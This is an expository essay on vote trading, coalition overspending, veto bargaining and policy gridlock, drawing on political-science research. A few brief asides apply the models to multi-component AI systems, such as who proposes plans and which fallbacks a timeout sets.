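scoreᵢ = Σₖ (strength of feeling on *k*) × (votes held on *k*)

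In a simple swap, two members each give up deciding votes on bills they care less about and gain votes on bills they care more about. This raises both members' scores, but the number of votes is limited, so the scores cannot rise forever and trading has to stop.

The score measures the votes a member holds, not how well things turn out for her. Ada starts with one vote on each of the six bills, two of which are her own, so her score is 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14. In each swap, she gives up a vote worth 2 and gets one worth 3. After all the pairs have traded, everyone's score has risen from 14 to 16, but everyone's payoff has fallen from 0 to −2.

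If members trade only in pairs and exchange no superfluous votes, every sequence of trades ends when no pair can gain from another trade. Trades among larger groups can cycle. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, four members of a committee of seven each have a payoff of −1 because four bills are passing. The four exchange votes so that all the bills fail, which raises each member's payoff to 0. Two of them then trade back so that their own two bills pass, which raises their payoffs to 1 and lowers the other pair's to −2. The other pair then does the same, and all four return to −1.

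The effect on welfare depends on who can trade with whom. If the whole committee can make a deal together, any stable allocation produces a Pareto efficient result, because otherwise everyone would agree to change it. If only pairs can trade, a stable allocation may produce an inefficient one. With all six bills passed and every member at −2, no pair can improve its position, although all three members would be better off if they cancelled the swaps together.

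The theorem rules out permanent losses only when every member shares them. It doesn't stop temporary losses from recurring or protect a member left out of a trade. Once Ada, Ben and Cleo have cancelled their swaps, the first swap benefits both traders again, so they can start over. Trading can end for good if Ada and Ben trade both of their bills with each other. The result, 2 for each of them and −8 for Cleo, is stable and efficient, since any change that helps Cleo would hurt Ada or Ben. But it leaves the three of them 4 worse off in total than if nobody had traded.

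In the one model of farsighted trading that Casella and Macé discuss, members judge a trade by where the whole sequence will end, yet they do worse in some respects than shortsighted members. There may be no stable allocation that farsighted trading can reach, and if there is one, it never delivers the Condorcet winner. Casella and Macé note that other definitions of foresight might lead to different results.

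### Vote trading in the laboratory

*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) describes an experiment that tested whether people trade as the theory predicts. In sessions at Columbia University in November 2014, 85 students were put into committees of five. Each student started with one vote on each proposal and saw a table of what every member stood to win on each. Students could post offers, such as a vote on A for a vote on B. When somebody accepted an offer, the student who made it saw how the trade would change the result and could still cancel it. The market stayed open for two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade, and the computer then cast everyone's votes according to their interests. The students played one game with two proposals and two games with three.

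| | Two proposals | Three proposals, game 1 | Three proposals, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trades per round | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Rounds ending in a stable allocation | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Trades that immediately benefited both traders | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| The same, if trading were random | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Members also ended up with more or fewer votes than they started with in every case where the theory predicted it. The stability figures are weaker evidence, because a committee can become stable by chance. Any trade that turns a narrow majority into a comfortable one removes the pivotal votes that profitable swaps need. In the two-proposal game, a single random trade from an unstable allocation had at least a 30% chance of ending all profitable trading. The students still came closer to stability than simulated random traders did.

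Most trades were not the kind the theory describes. In every game, more than 40% of trades changed nobody's payoff. Many students collected votes on proposals they cared about even when the extra votes made no difference, perhaps as insurance against later trades by others. They showed little sign of looking further ahead than that. In the two three-proposal games, only about 4% and 6% of trades left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they traded, while about 12% and 14% ended in losses.

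In all three games, the most common result was the one sincere voting would have produced, as the theory predicted for two of them. In game 1, the theory predicted that trading would pass two more proposals, making two members better off and three worse off. The students often did not reach that result, because their superfluous trades had enlarged the majorities and kept the original result from changing. Traders who worked out every swap correctly would not be accidentally protected from it.

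None of the experiment's three games had payoffs like those in the six-bill example, where the theory predicts a loss for everyone. The experiment therefore did not test whether a committee's trades would leave every member worse off, but it is good evidence that people look for profitable trades and tend to stop when none are left.

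## How can a bargain go further than any member wanted?

In the six-bill example, each swap benefited the members who made it, but the swaps together left every member worse off. A deal can also go further than any member wanted while still benefiting everyone who made it, and then nobody inside the group has a reason to call it off.

### A deal that suits both members

Take again the two members who disagree about defence and welfare. A wants to spend 10 on defence and nothing on welfare, B wants the reverse, and each cares three times as much about its own budget as about the other's. If *x* is the defence budget and *y* the welfare budget, and neither can exceed 10, their losses are:

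A's loss = 3(10 − *x*) + *y*

B's loss = *x* + 3(10 − *y*)

They could compromise and spend 5 on each issue, in which case they would lose 20 each. Or A could accept a full welfare budget in return for a full defence budget. Each would then get everything it wanted on the issue it cares about more and lose only 10 on the other. The last column of the table is for a taxpayer who loses 1 for every unit spent.

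| Budgets (defence, welfare) | A's loss | B's loss | Taxpayer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decides alone (10, 0) | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| B decides alone (0, 10) | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Midpoint (5, 5) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Trade (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The trade leads to an outcome outside the range the members wanted, but it is efficient for them. Their total loss is 60 − 2*x* − 2*y*, which is smallest when both budgets are at their maximum.

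The taxpayer would be better off if either member ruled alone. The trade still leaves the three people with a smaller total loss, 40 compared with 50 at the midpoint. The trade would do net harm only if the taxpayer lost more than 2 for every unit spent. In the earlier example of the discount campaign and the spare servers, the company was in the taxpayer's position.

Trading can also lead to less total spending than either member wanted. Suppose each member minds spending on the other's budget three times as much as it minds an equal cut in its own. They would then agree to spend nothing on either budget, because each would lose 10, rather than the 20 it would lose at the midpoint. The total would be as far outside the range they wanted as it is when trading leads to overspending.

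### Three programmes with a shared cost

A group can also overshoot without trading anything, if its members simply leave one another alone. Suppose three members each run a programme and choose its size, *g*. A member gains 6 for each unit of its own programme. Every member also bears a cost equal to half the square of *G*, the total size of all three programmes:

payoff = 6*g* − *G*²/2

If a member expands its programme slightly, it gains 6 and loses *G* per added unit. Members therefore keep expanding until the total, *G*, reaches 6. If the programmes are the same size, each member gains 12 from its own programme and loses 18, for a payoff of −6.

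If the members chose the total together, they would count the loss to all three, which rises by 3*G* per unit, and stop at a total of 2. Each would then gain 4 and lose 2, for a payoff of +2. Running no programmes would give everyone 0, which is still better than what they get by choosing separately.

The members can't stay at 2 without an agreement, because any member who adds one unit gains 6 and loses 2.5. The other two also lose 2.5 each and gain nothing.

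The same reasoning works for *n* members who each gain *b* per unit. They stop at *G* = *b* when they decide separately but would stop at *G* = *b*/*n* if they decided together, so the total is *n* times too large. If the programmes are equal in size, each member's payoff is *b*²(1/*n* − 1/2), which is zero for two members and negative for any larger group.

Economists call this a common-pool problem. As Ylisalo (2019) explains in *Not always on an equal footing*, Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen formalised it in 1981 for American legislatures. In their model, each representative counts all the benefits to the home district but only part of the costs, and a norm entitles every district to something. The resulting waste grows with the number of districts.

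The shared-cost outcome is worse for the members as a group, but it is within the range of what they wanted. Each member, deciding alone, would set its own programme to 6 and the other two to 0. The average of those three choices is 2 for each programme, which is the outcome the members reach.

### Snyder's theory of overexpansion

The best-known attempt to explain real disasters this way is *Myths of Empire* (1991), in which the political scientist Jack Snyder asks why great powers of the industrial age so often expanded until they were losing more than they gained and other states allied against them. His answer begins with groups that each have a narrow interest in one part of a programme of expansion, such as colonies, armaments or economic self-sufficiency. These groups trade support and end up with a policy more aggressive than any of them wanted.

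The coalition then has to justify the policy to everyone else. Its members, and the statesmen who try to reconcile their demands, argue that the country can be safe only if it expands. Snyder calls such arguments myths and sorts them into three kinds. The first is that each conquest makes the country stronger, while one small loss will set off a chain of others. The second is that the attacker has the advantage. The third is that threats will make enemies back down and neutral states join the stronger side.

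In time, many of the people who spread these arguments come to believe them. In a later essay, *Imperial Temptations*, Snyder (2003) writes that Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers knew they were manipulating the public, but that their audiences, including the generation that formed the Nazi movement, sincerely believed what they were told. Leaders who want to change course then find they have convinced too many people, including some of their own colleagues.

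Germany before 1914 is the clearest illustration. It industrialised late and fast, which left it with large cartels and landowners whose interests diverged from those of commerce. Howl at Pluto's blog post *Quote of the day* (2013) reproduces a passage from the book in which Snyder lists what each elite group obtained. The landowners got grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. The navy and heavy industry got a fleet, which antagonised Britain. The army got an offensive war plan that made enemies of nearly all the rest of Europe.

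This resembles the shared-cost example, because the harm from making enemies grows faster than their number. A country with one hostile neighbour can look for allies among the others until it has provoked them too. If each programme makes one enemy and the harm is half the square of the number of enemies, one programme does 0.5 units of harm and three do 4.5. Each group could think the harm from its own demand was tolerable and be roughly right, provided the other groups did not get theirs.

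The myths did much to sustain Japan's expansion between the wars. Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, a staff officer who helped instigate the occupation of Manchuria, decided in the early 1920s that all-out war with the United States was inevitable. Yet he expected the Americans to stand by while Japan conquered, piece by piece, the resources it would need to fight them. After each conquest, Japan was still not self-sufficient. When a civilian planning board pointed out contradictions in the militarists' thinking, its experts were thanked and then lost their jobs. Stuck in a war in China and under an American oil embargo, Japan seized the Indonesian oil fields and attacked Pearl Harbor.

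Other powers also expanded too far, but Snyder thinks they learned more from the reaction. Britain, drained by the war in South Africa, repaired relations with France and Russia to concentrate on Germany. The United States pulled back after Vietnam. Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* (2012), a blog post by the political scientist Robert Kelly, explains why the theory predicts this difference. Countries that industrialised early had many interest groups, none of which dominated the state. The Soviet Union, which industrialised very late, had a central authority strong enough to discipline them. In Germany and Japan, which fell in between, groups could bargain but were too few to balance one another.

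### Objections to Snyder

Kelly summarises Snyder's theory as a sequence that runs from late development through cartels, coalitions and propaganda to encirclement, war and defeat. He thinks it has almost too many parts. He also notes that Japan is its only non-Western case and that Snyder admits it cannot explain empires before industrialisation. With five countries and so many steps, it is hard to tell which steps mattered.

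John Mearsheimer, who explains war by the balance of power between states, rejects the domestic-bargaining account of 1914. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Howl at Pluto, he calls Germany's decision "a calculated risk" and denies that strange strategic ideas drove the country into a war it was sure to lose. Germany did nearly win. If he is right, its leaders took a bad gamble knowing the risks, and domestic bargaining has less to explain. His objection is weaker when applied to the policies of the preceding twenty years, which had left Germany with so many enemies by 1914.

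Another commenter on the blog objects that the elites were less divided than the logrolling account suggests. They shared a horror of giving up power to the lower classes, and the fleet served several of their purposes. It brought heavy industry orders during a downturn, appealed to middle-class nationalists and offered jobs to dockyard workers who might otherwise have supported the Social Democrats. It also kept military spending up without enlarging the army, which would have meant commissioning officers from outside the usual families. On this view, much of the elite wanted the fleet for its own reasons, and nobody needed to offer them a tariff in return for their support.

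An extreme policy isn't enough to show that logrolling produced it. A tariff and a fleet look the same whether two groups traded votes for them or each policy had enough support by itself. To show that a bargain produced the excess, a historian needs evidence that one group would have opposed the other's programme if it had got nothing in return.

Snyder's choice of cases also matters, because all five countries were great powers and he studied each at its most expansionist. He claims that states overexpand more often than they underexpand, but Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of anonymous student notes, reasonably asks what test supports this. Countries that turned down a profitable conquest leave less evidence than countries that ruined themselves by expanding.

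Researchers have since tested related ideas on larger samples of foreign-policy decisions. *Explaining Extremity in the Foreign Policies of Parliamentary Democracies* (Beasley and Kaarbo, 2014) treats logrolling as one of four possible reasons why coalitions act in extreme ways. Budgets are easier to measure than foreign policy, and coalition governments pass one every year.

### Do more governing parties spend more?

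Bawn and Rosenbluth (2006), in *Short versus Long Coalitions*, ask whether three interest groups get different policies when one party represents them all than when each has its own party. They imagine a society of five groups, three of them in government. A project of size *x* gives a benefit of *x* to only one group and costs *x*², which all five groups share equally.

A party that answers to one group weighs a benefit of *x* against that group's share of the cost, *x*²/5. The best size is 5/2. A party that answers to all three governing groups weighs the same benefit against three shares, 3*x*²/5, and the best size falls to 5/6. When several parties govern together, each one sets policy on the issue it cares about most and lets its partners do the same. Their formulas give these results:

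| Who governs | Sizes of the three projects | Total cost | Payoffs of the three governing groups | Payoff of each excluded group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party for all three groups | 5/6, 5/6, 5/6 | 2.08 | 0.42 each | −0.42 |
| One party for two groups, one for the third | 5/4, 5/4, 5/2 | 9.38 | −0.63, −0.63, 0.63 | −1.88 |
| Three parties | 5/2, 5/2, 5/2 | 18.75 | −1.25 each | −3.75 |

In the three-party result, each governing group wanted one large project and got three, and all five groups would be better off under the single party. Yet a small party that cut its own project would only hurt its voters, because it doesn't control the other two. In the middle row, the group with its own party does better than its partners, so voters are tempted to support narrow parties where the electoral system gives such parties seats.

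Bawn and Rosenbluth then studied 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 1998. Governments had 2.2 parties on average, and public spending averaged 45.8% of GDP. They compared each year's spending with the number of parties in office the year before, when the budget would have passed. They controlled for the previous year's spending, the state of the economy, the age of the population, the government's ideology and the number of parties in parliament.

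An extra governing party was associated with additional spending of 0.28% of GDP. Comparing each country only with itself raised the estimate to between 0.45% and 0.47%. In an economy of average size for the sample, all these estimates fall between $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion a year. Spending carries over from one year to the next, so the effect would build up if the extra party stayed in government, eventually reaching about 2.7% of GDP under the 0.45% estimate.

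The number of parties in parliament made no clear difference once the number of parties in government was taken into account. This is evidence against a rival account in which every party in parliament gets a share of the spoils.

The study is less decisive about whether the extra spending does harm. In the model, the same three groups govern in every row of the table, but the data do not show which groups each government represented. An extra party may represent people whom the previous government ignored, and some of the extra spending may benefit them enough to justify its cost. Bawn and Rosenbluth acknowledge that countries with many governing parties also tend to have less income inequality, a possible long-run benefit that their model leaves out.

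In *How Do Electoral Rules Shape Party Structures, Government Coalitions, and Economic Policies?*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini reach a similar result with a different approach. Using data from up to 50 democracies, they find that majoritarian elections are associated with lower government spending, because such elections produce fewer parties and so fewer coalition governments.

### Overspending or deadlock?

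Coalition partners might also block one another. Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010), in *Public Spending, Public Deficits and Government Coalitions*, reasoned that if every party can veto budget changes, a coalition will find it hard to cut spending after a deficit and equally hard to raise it after a surplus. They tested this on 32 parliamentary democracies between 1972 and 2000, using central-government spending excluding interest payments and military spending.

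Their estimates predict the following levels of spending, as a share of GDP:

| Previous year's budget | One party in government | Four parties in government |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit of 23.3% of GDP | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| Deficit of 2.9% | 31.0% | 31.4% |
| Surplus of 2.0% | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| Surplus of 22.6% | 36.3% | 31.3% |

The four-party government spends almost the same amount regardless of the previous year's budget, while the single-party government's spending rises and falls with it. The first and last rows show the most extreme budgets in the sample, and the gap between the two governments is much smaller in ordinary years. They spend the same amount after a deficit of about 1.4% of GDP.

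Blais and colleagues think this explains the earlier result, because coalitions spend more than single parties when there is a deficit, and about 70% of the cases that Bawn and Rosenbluth studied had one. But this seems to explain only part of the difference between the two studies' estimates. After a deficit of 2.9%, the average in the newer sample, three extra parties add 0.4% of GDP to spending, or about 0.13% each. That is less than half of the lowest estimate in the older study, though the two teams measured spending differently.

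The veto result also depends on the sample. Among the richer countries of the OECD, the number of parties no longer had a statistically significant effect on how spending responded to deficits, but the ideological distance between them still did. This suggests that three parties that agree about the budget may behave much like a single party.

Ylisalo found no direct link between the number of governing parties and spending in 30 European countries. But spending did rise with the number of parties where both the parties had roughly equal voting power and officials were relatively likely to use public authority for favours. The first condition makes sense because a weak partner cannot insist on its programme. The second makes sense because voters who doubt that the state will carry out broad policies have more reason to ask their party for particular benefits.

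The evidence suggests that excess depends on what each member controls, and it doesn't support a general rule that more members mean more excess. A party that can enlarge its own budget without its partners' consent will push the total up. If every change needs their consent, the total will tend to stay where it is.

### Does each minister rule a domain?

Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle's well-known model of coalition government assumes the first kind of control. Each policy area belongs to a ministry, the parties divide the ministries among themselves, and each minister carries out their own party's ideal policy in that area. The coalition's programme can therefore follow one party's wishes on agriculture and another's on defence. The defence and welfare trade has the same structure, and the resulting programme can lie outside any mixture of what the parties wanted overall.

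Bäck, Müller and Nyblade (2016), in *Multiparty government and economic policy-making*, consider this picture incomplete. When researchers asked country experts about the assumption of ministerial independence, the experts gave it only very modest support. Ministers do strongly influence policy in their departments, but their coalition partners have several ways to restrain them.

One remedy is a strong finance minister who can refuse other ministers' demands. This works better in a single-party government, because coalition partners suspect a finance minister from another party of favouring friends. Coalitions more often negotiate spending limits for each ministry before they take office. In the shared-cost example, such an agreement would fix the total at 2 instead of letting each member choose the size of its own programme.

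Parliamentary rules can also help restrain spending. Martin and Vanberg (2013), in *Multiparty Government, Fiscal Institutions, and Public Spending*, studied rules that cap the size of the budget, limit amendments or require anyone proposing more money for one purpose to find savings elsewhere. According to Bäck and colleagues, Martin and Vanberg found that such rules greatly reduce the pressure that extra parties put on spending, and can even remove it. The requirement to find savings works because a party must fund its proposal by cutting spending that its partners will defend.

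Bäck and colleagues examined written coalition agreements in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 1998. A comprehensive agreement significantly reduced the effect of extra parties on spending where the prime minister was weak. A vague agreement is unlikely to help, because a minister can fit almost any project under it, and even the drafters of a detailed one cannot foresee everything that will happen during a government's term. The study overlaps with Bawn and Rosenbluth's, which covered the same years and the same number of countries, so it is better read as a refinement of their result than as a separate confirmation.

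Partners can also police each other in parliament. When a minister sends a bill to the legislature, the other governing parties can question it in committee, delay it and amend it. In earlier work on Germany and the Netherlands, Martin and Vanberg found that bills on which the governing parties disagreed took longer to pass and changed more. This is evidence against the idea that ministers control their domains alone. It is better evidence of scrutiny than of where policy ends up, because a heavily amended bill may still favour the minister who drafted it.

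An outsider may not be able to tell which party got what it wanted. In a separate study of coalition bargaining, Martin and Vanberg argue that the visible parts of a deal, such as the number of ministries each party receives, are often a poor measure of the parties' influence, because a party may have made concessions on less visible matters. A composite system could pose the same problem; a principal who sees that each component has its own budget still doesn't know whether the component controls that budget or needs the other components to approve it.

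When members of a bargain police each other, they protect themselves more reliably than they protect anyone else. In the shared-cost example, every member wants the others to spend less, so each has a reason to inspect their programmes and object. In the defence and welfare trade, either member could complain about the other's budget, but doing so would put its own budget at risk. Both are better off keeping quiet, and the taxpayer who pays the extra 10 has no say in the bargain.

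## When do vetoes restrain an outlier, and when do they empower it?

A coalition partner that can block any change tends to keep spending where it is. But a partner whose consent the others need can also ask for something in return, and an outlier might ask for a great deal. Whether the outlier gets what it asks for depends largely on what happens if talks fail and on who makes the offers.

### The changes that everyone accepts

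In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis sets out the best-known theory of vetoes. He starts from the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Any new policy has to come from this set, because a veto player won't agree to a policy it likes less than the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The set also shrinks as veto players' ideal points move apart. When it is small, large changes are impossible, a condition Tsebelis calls policy stability.

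Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, imagines a parliament of five equal parties. If any three can pass a law, many policies can beat the status quo. If three parties form a lasting coalition, each gains a veto, and only policies that all three prefer to the status quo can pass. Governments in the European Union each had a veto in practice until the Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987, led them to decide many questions by qualified majority. They then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years.

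Counting vetoes can mislead. A veto player whose ideal point lies between those of the others makes no difference, because it will accept any change that the players on both sides of it accept. A French president's veto therefore matters little when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. It mattered a good deal when François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its decrees.

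Tsebelis does not consider stability good or bad in itself. In his account, a country with many veto players will keep running deficits of the size it is used to, whether large, as Italy's were, or small, as Switzerland's were.

### A moderate and an outlier on one line

Suppose two members must choose a point on a line. The moderate wants 0, the outlier wants 10, and each member's loss is the distance between the chosen point and the one it wants. Both hold vetoes. One of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the other accepts if it is no worse than the fallback.

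If the fallback is −9, the moderate would lose 9 without a deal, so it will accept any policy up to 9. If the outlier makes the offer, it proposes 9. If the moderate makes the offer, it proposes 0, and the outlier accepts because −9 is much worse. With the same fallback, ideal points and vetoes, changing who makes the offer can move the policy from the moderate's ideal point almost to the outlier's.

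| Fallback | Policies both accept | If the outlier proposes | If the moderate proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 0 |
| −9 | −9 to 9 | 9 | 0 |
| −3 | −3 to 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Only 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 | 6 to 14 | 10 | 6 |

With a fallback of 1, the policy stays at 1 whoever proposes, because any move up hurts the moderate and any move down hurts the outlier. The moderate's veto restrains the outlier almost completely. With a fallback of 6, the outlier's veto protects a policy that already favours it, though the outlier can't get anything more. This fits Tsebelis's observation that control of the agenda matters less as the set of acceptable changes shrinks.

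Adding a third veto player at 4 would not change any result in the table. Adding one at −3 would help the moderate when the fallback is −9, because that player would reject any outcome above 3.

In the basic model, from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), an agenda setter puts a proposal to a vote against a default. Oregon's school budgets offer a test of this model. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected a school levy often defaulted to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

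The same arrangement is common inside organisations. Cameron and McCarty (2004) give the example of a subordinate who proposes an alternative to current policy, which a superior can accept or reject. A principal who approves plans drafted by an AI system is in the superior's position. If rejecting a plan means missing a deadline, the principal may approve something far from what they wanted, because the veto protects them only from plans worse than missing the deadline.

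### What the outlier needs besides a veto

Few real proposers have this much power. One reason is that they may not know what the other side will accept. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who is unsure of the veto player's ideal point and can offer a menu instead of a single policy. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the proposer's best menu contains everything between the status quo and the proposer's ideal point. In the example with a fallback of −9, the moderate would pick 0 from this menu. A proposer who can make a second offer is also weaker, because the moderate may turn down 9 in the hope of a better offer.

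If neither member can make a final offer, they have to bargain. Nash proposed that two bargainers on an equal footing would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. With a fallback of −9, a policy *x* between 0 and 9 gives the moderate a gain of 9 − *x* and the outlier a gain of 9 + *x*. The product is 81 − *x*², which is largest when *x* is 0. The outlier's only gain is avoiding −9, because it has more to lose from a breakdown.

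The result changes if breakdown hurts the outlier less than the moderate. Suppose that failed talks leave the group with no policy, and that the moderate then loses 12 and the outlier only 4. The outlier will now refuse anything below 6. The moderate's best offer is therefore 6, so the outlier does well even when someone else controls the agenda. Bargaining under Nash's rule leads to 9, and an outlier that makes the offer gets 10.

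A veto's effect also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a third member wants 1, any two members can decide, and the fallback is −9 again. The members at 0 and 1 can settle between themselves and ignore the outlier if anyone can make proposals, but not if only the outlier can. In that case, the member at 1 will accept anything up to 11, so the outlier proposes 10 and wins two to one. The outlier could get only 9 when the moderate had a veto, so removing the veto has made the outcome slightly more extreme.

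A member who holds the only veto can play the others off against each other. Suppose three members divide 100 points, and any change needs two votes, including the veto player's. At first A and B have 50 each. The veto player offers A 51, keeps 49 and leaves B with nothing. Next it offers B 1 point, takes 99 and leaves A with nothing. Each offer gives the member who accepts it one more point than that member had before. A and B would rather go back to 50 each, but they can't without the veto player's vote. Farsighted members would resist the first offer because they foresee the second, though this may only slow the process.

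The sole right to make proposals can be worth even more than this. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the status quo that earlier votes have produced. She always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original default, even though the voters can see what she is doing and she can't make binding promises. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, such as several issues or a budget to divide. A member with a veto who preferred the original default could prevent this by refusing every proposal.

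So an outlier needs more than a veto to pull a group to its side. It must control what is proposed or be able to withstand a breakdown better than the others. The others must also dislike the fallback and be unable to proceed without the outlier. A small party in a coalition can bring down the government and still fail to control its policy, if its partners can accept an election or find another ally. In a composite system, the designer sets most of these conditions, perhaps without noticing. For example, a timeout that cancels the job is a fallback, and the component that drafts the plans is the proposer.

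### When today's deal is tomorrow's fallback

In all these examples except the division of 100 points, the group decides once. Many groups decide repeatedly, and each agreement stays in force until they reach another. Dziuda and Loeper (2011) note in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* that more than half of the US federal budget continues from year to year by default. Even if every legislator wants to spend more in a recession, fiscal conservatives may refuse because they expect their opponents to veto a return to lower spending once the economy recovers. Their opponents may refuse cuts during a boom because they expect fiscal conservatives to veto a return to higher spending in the next recession.

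In a small example, Saver and Spender choose between high and low spending each year, and the policy changes only if both agree. In ordinary years, which make up 60% of the total, Saver prefers low spending, Spender prefers high, and whichever gets the wrong policy loses 2. Mild recessions, severe recessions, mild booms and severe booms each make up another 10%. Both prefer high spending in a recession and low spending in a boom. The right policy is worth 2 to each of them in a mild case and 5 in a severe one. Both value future years almost as much as the present one.

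1. Spending is low and a mild recession begins. Agreeing to high spending would gain Saver 2 now. But Spender would then block a return to low spending in ordinary years. Even if both can be relied on to agree in every later recession and boom, an average of 1.5 ordinary years (0.6 ÷ 0.4) will pass first, at a cost to Saver of 3. Saver refuses. In a mild boom, Spender refuses to cut spending for the same reason.
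2. The two now vote differently in 80% of years, so a policy stays in place for an average of four more years (0.8 ÷ 0.2), three of them ordinary. Conceding the fallback therefore costs 6, which is more than the 5 at stake in a severe recession or boom. Now they refuse in those years too.
3. They never agree again, and the policy never changes, although they want the same thing in 40% of years.

Each member defends its preferred fallback because it expects to disagree later, not because it is stubborn or mistaken about the economy. Defending the fallback makes disagreement more common, which makes the fallback still more valuable. Dziuda and Loeper compare the resulting behaviour to partisanship. It is driven by each member's position relative to the other. Even if both members favour high spending on average, the one who favours it less will still defend low spending, because the fallback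 matters only when they disagree.

In the 2011 draft's main result, complete gridlock required members to be patient and to have sufficiently different preferences. The published article, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), shows that under certain conditions, gridlock can occur even between members with arbitrarily similar preferences, as long as they are patient enough.

Expectations help explain how this is possible. Suppose only one year in a hundred is ordinary, and the rest are split evenly between recessions and booms. If Saver and Spender trust each other to agree in every recession and boom, each loses almost nothing by conceding the fallback, and they agree. But if each expects the other never to concede again, giving up the fallback loses it an average of 0.02 a year from then on. Over 250 years this adds up to 5, as much as is at stake in a severe recession. No legislature plans that far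 ahead, but components that made a decision every minute would make 250 in just over four hours.

The model leaves out several ways of escaping deadlock. Its members can't pay each other or sign a contract to cut spending again when the recession ends. A logroll could also end the deadlock if Saver accepted higher spending in return for a concession on another issue. The model also assumes that members don't reward or punish one another for past votes. Dziuda and Loeper defend this assumption for legislatures, where members come and go, but it is less suited to a standing committee of AI agents with good records. Such a committee might learn to cooperate, so the model is better evidence that deadlock can happen than that it usually will.

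### Why requiring more consent makes it worse

In this model, the distortion disappears under simple majority rule. One member in the middle of the group decides every vote and can reverse any policy next year, so it has no reason to defend a fallback and votes for whatever it prefers at the time.

If a change needs more support than that, members further from the middle can block it. They disagree with one another more often than members near the middle do, so the group changes policy less often even if everyone votes sincerely. Because each policy then lasts longer, the blocking members have more reason to defend the one they prefer. Dziuda and Loeper (2018) conclude in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* that earlier work underestimated how much checks and balances slow change, because it included the extra disagreement but left out this change in how members vote. They also find that the effect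 grows when conditions are more volatile and when members expect future policymakers to be further apart.

A rule that makes one kind of change harder can backfire. The US Senate's Byrd Rule, in effect, requires more votes to raise the budget deficit than to lower it. Supporters of spending may therefore oppose cuts in good times, because they know the cuts would be hard to reverse. In Dziuda and Loeper's numerical example, three members choose between two policies, which can stand for a loose and a tight budget. Under simple majority rule, the loose budget is in force 69% of the time. Suppose instead that tightening the budget takes two votes but loosening it takes all three. This rule would cut the loose budget's share to 55% if members voted only on their current preferences, but when members look ahead, the share rises to 99.96%. The middle member almost never agrees to tighten, because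 undoing the decision would require everyone's consent.

### Harmful inaction is not extreme action

Saver and Spender's deadlock leaves both worse off than if they agreed in recessions and booms. But each sometimes wants the policy they are stuck with, and neither has pushed the other to an extreme. Counting failed agreements is therefore a poor way to tell whether a group tends towards extremes.

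Failing to agree becomes dangerous when the fallback is itself a high-magnitude action. Suppose a composite system runs an automated trading programme that keeps buying until all its components agree to stop it. A single component can keep the programme running by withholding its consent. If the fallback were instead to stop unless all the components agreed to continue, each component would still have a veto, but could use it only to shut the programme down.

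A sensible fallback can also become extreme when circumstances change. A spending level that was moderate when the members agreed on it may be reckless after a crash, and by then each member has a reason to defend it.

### Sending a delegate who wants something else

So far, each member has bargained for its own goals. But a principal may gain by sending a delegate whose goals differ from its own. Economists call this strategic delegation.

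In the example with a fallback of −9, the outlier could push the moderate to 9. Suppose the moderate sends a delegate in its place who wants −4.5. The delegate is as far from 0 as from −9, so it will accept nothing above 0. The outlier's best offer is now 0, which is what the moderate wanted. The delegate can reject offers the moderate would have accepted because it dislikes the fallback less than the moderate does.

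An outlier can use the same trick. With a fallback of 14, the moderate could hold the outlier to 6. If the outlier instead sends a delegate who wants 12, the delegate will refuse anything below 10, so the outlier gets its ideal point. But an extreme delegate doesn't help when the fallback is −9 and the moderate proposes, because a delegate who wants 20 dislikes −9 even more than the outlier does and will also accept 0.

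Besley and Coate (1999), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, apply the idea to districts that share a tax bill. In a simplified version of their model, two districts each elect a delegate and pay half the total cost of local roads. The delegates choose the spending that maximises their combined satisfaction. A typical voter values *g* units of roads in their district at 10 × ln(*g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If both delegates share the typical voter's tastes, each district gets 10 units. A delegate who values roads twice as much gets 20 units for their district, and the other district pays half the extra cost.

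| Delegates | District 1's payoff | District 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both typical | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| District 1 sends an enthusiast | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Both send enthusiasts | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Each district is better off sending an enthusiast whatever the other does, but when both do, both end up worse off than if they had sent typical voters. The delegates cooperate perfectly, but they serve their own preferences rather than those of typical voters. Besley and Coate also consider a legislature in which one randomly chosen delegate decides everything. A district then wants a delegate exactly like its typical voter, so the incentive to send an enthusiast comes from the delegates' willingness to compromise.

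Regions sometimes prefer a reluctant delegate to an enthusiastic one when they make decisions together. Dur and Roelfsema (2002), in *Why Does Centralisation Fail to Internalise Policy Externalities?*, consider costs that a common budget cannot cover, such as casualties in a peacekeeping mission or the burden of environmental rules on local industry. If enough of the cost falls on whoever acts, and others share the benefit, each region prefers a delegate who will leave the work to its neighbour, so the regions do too little.

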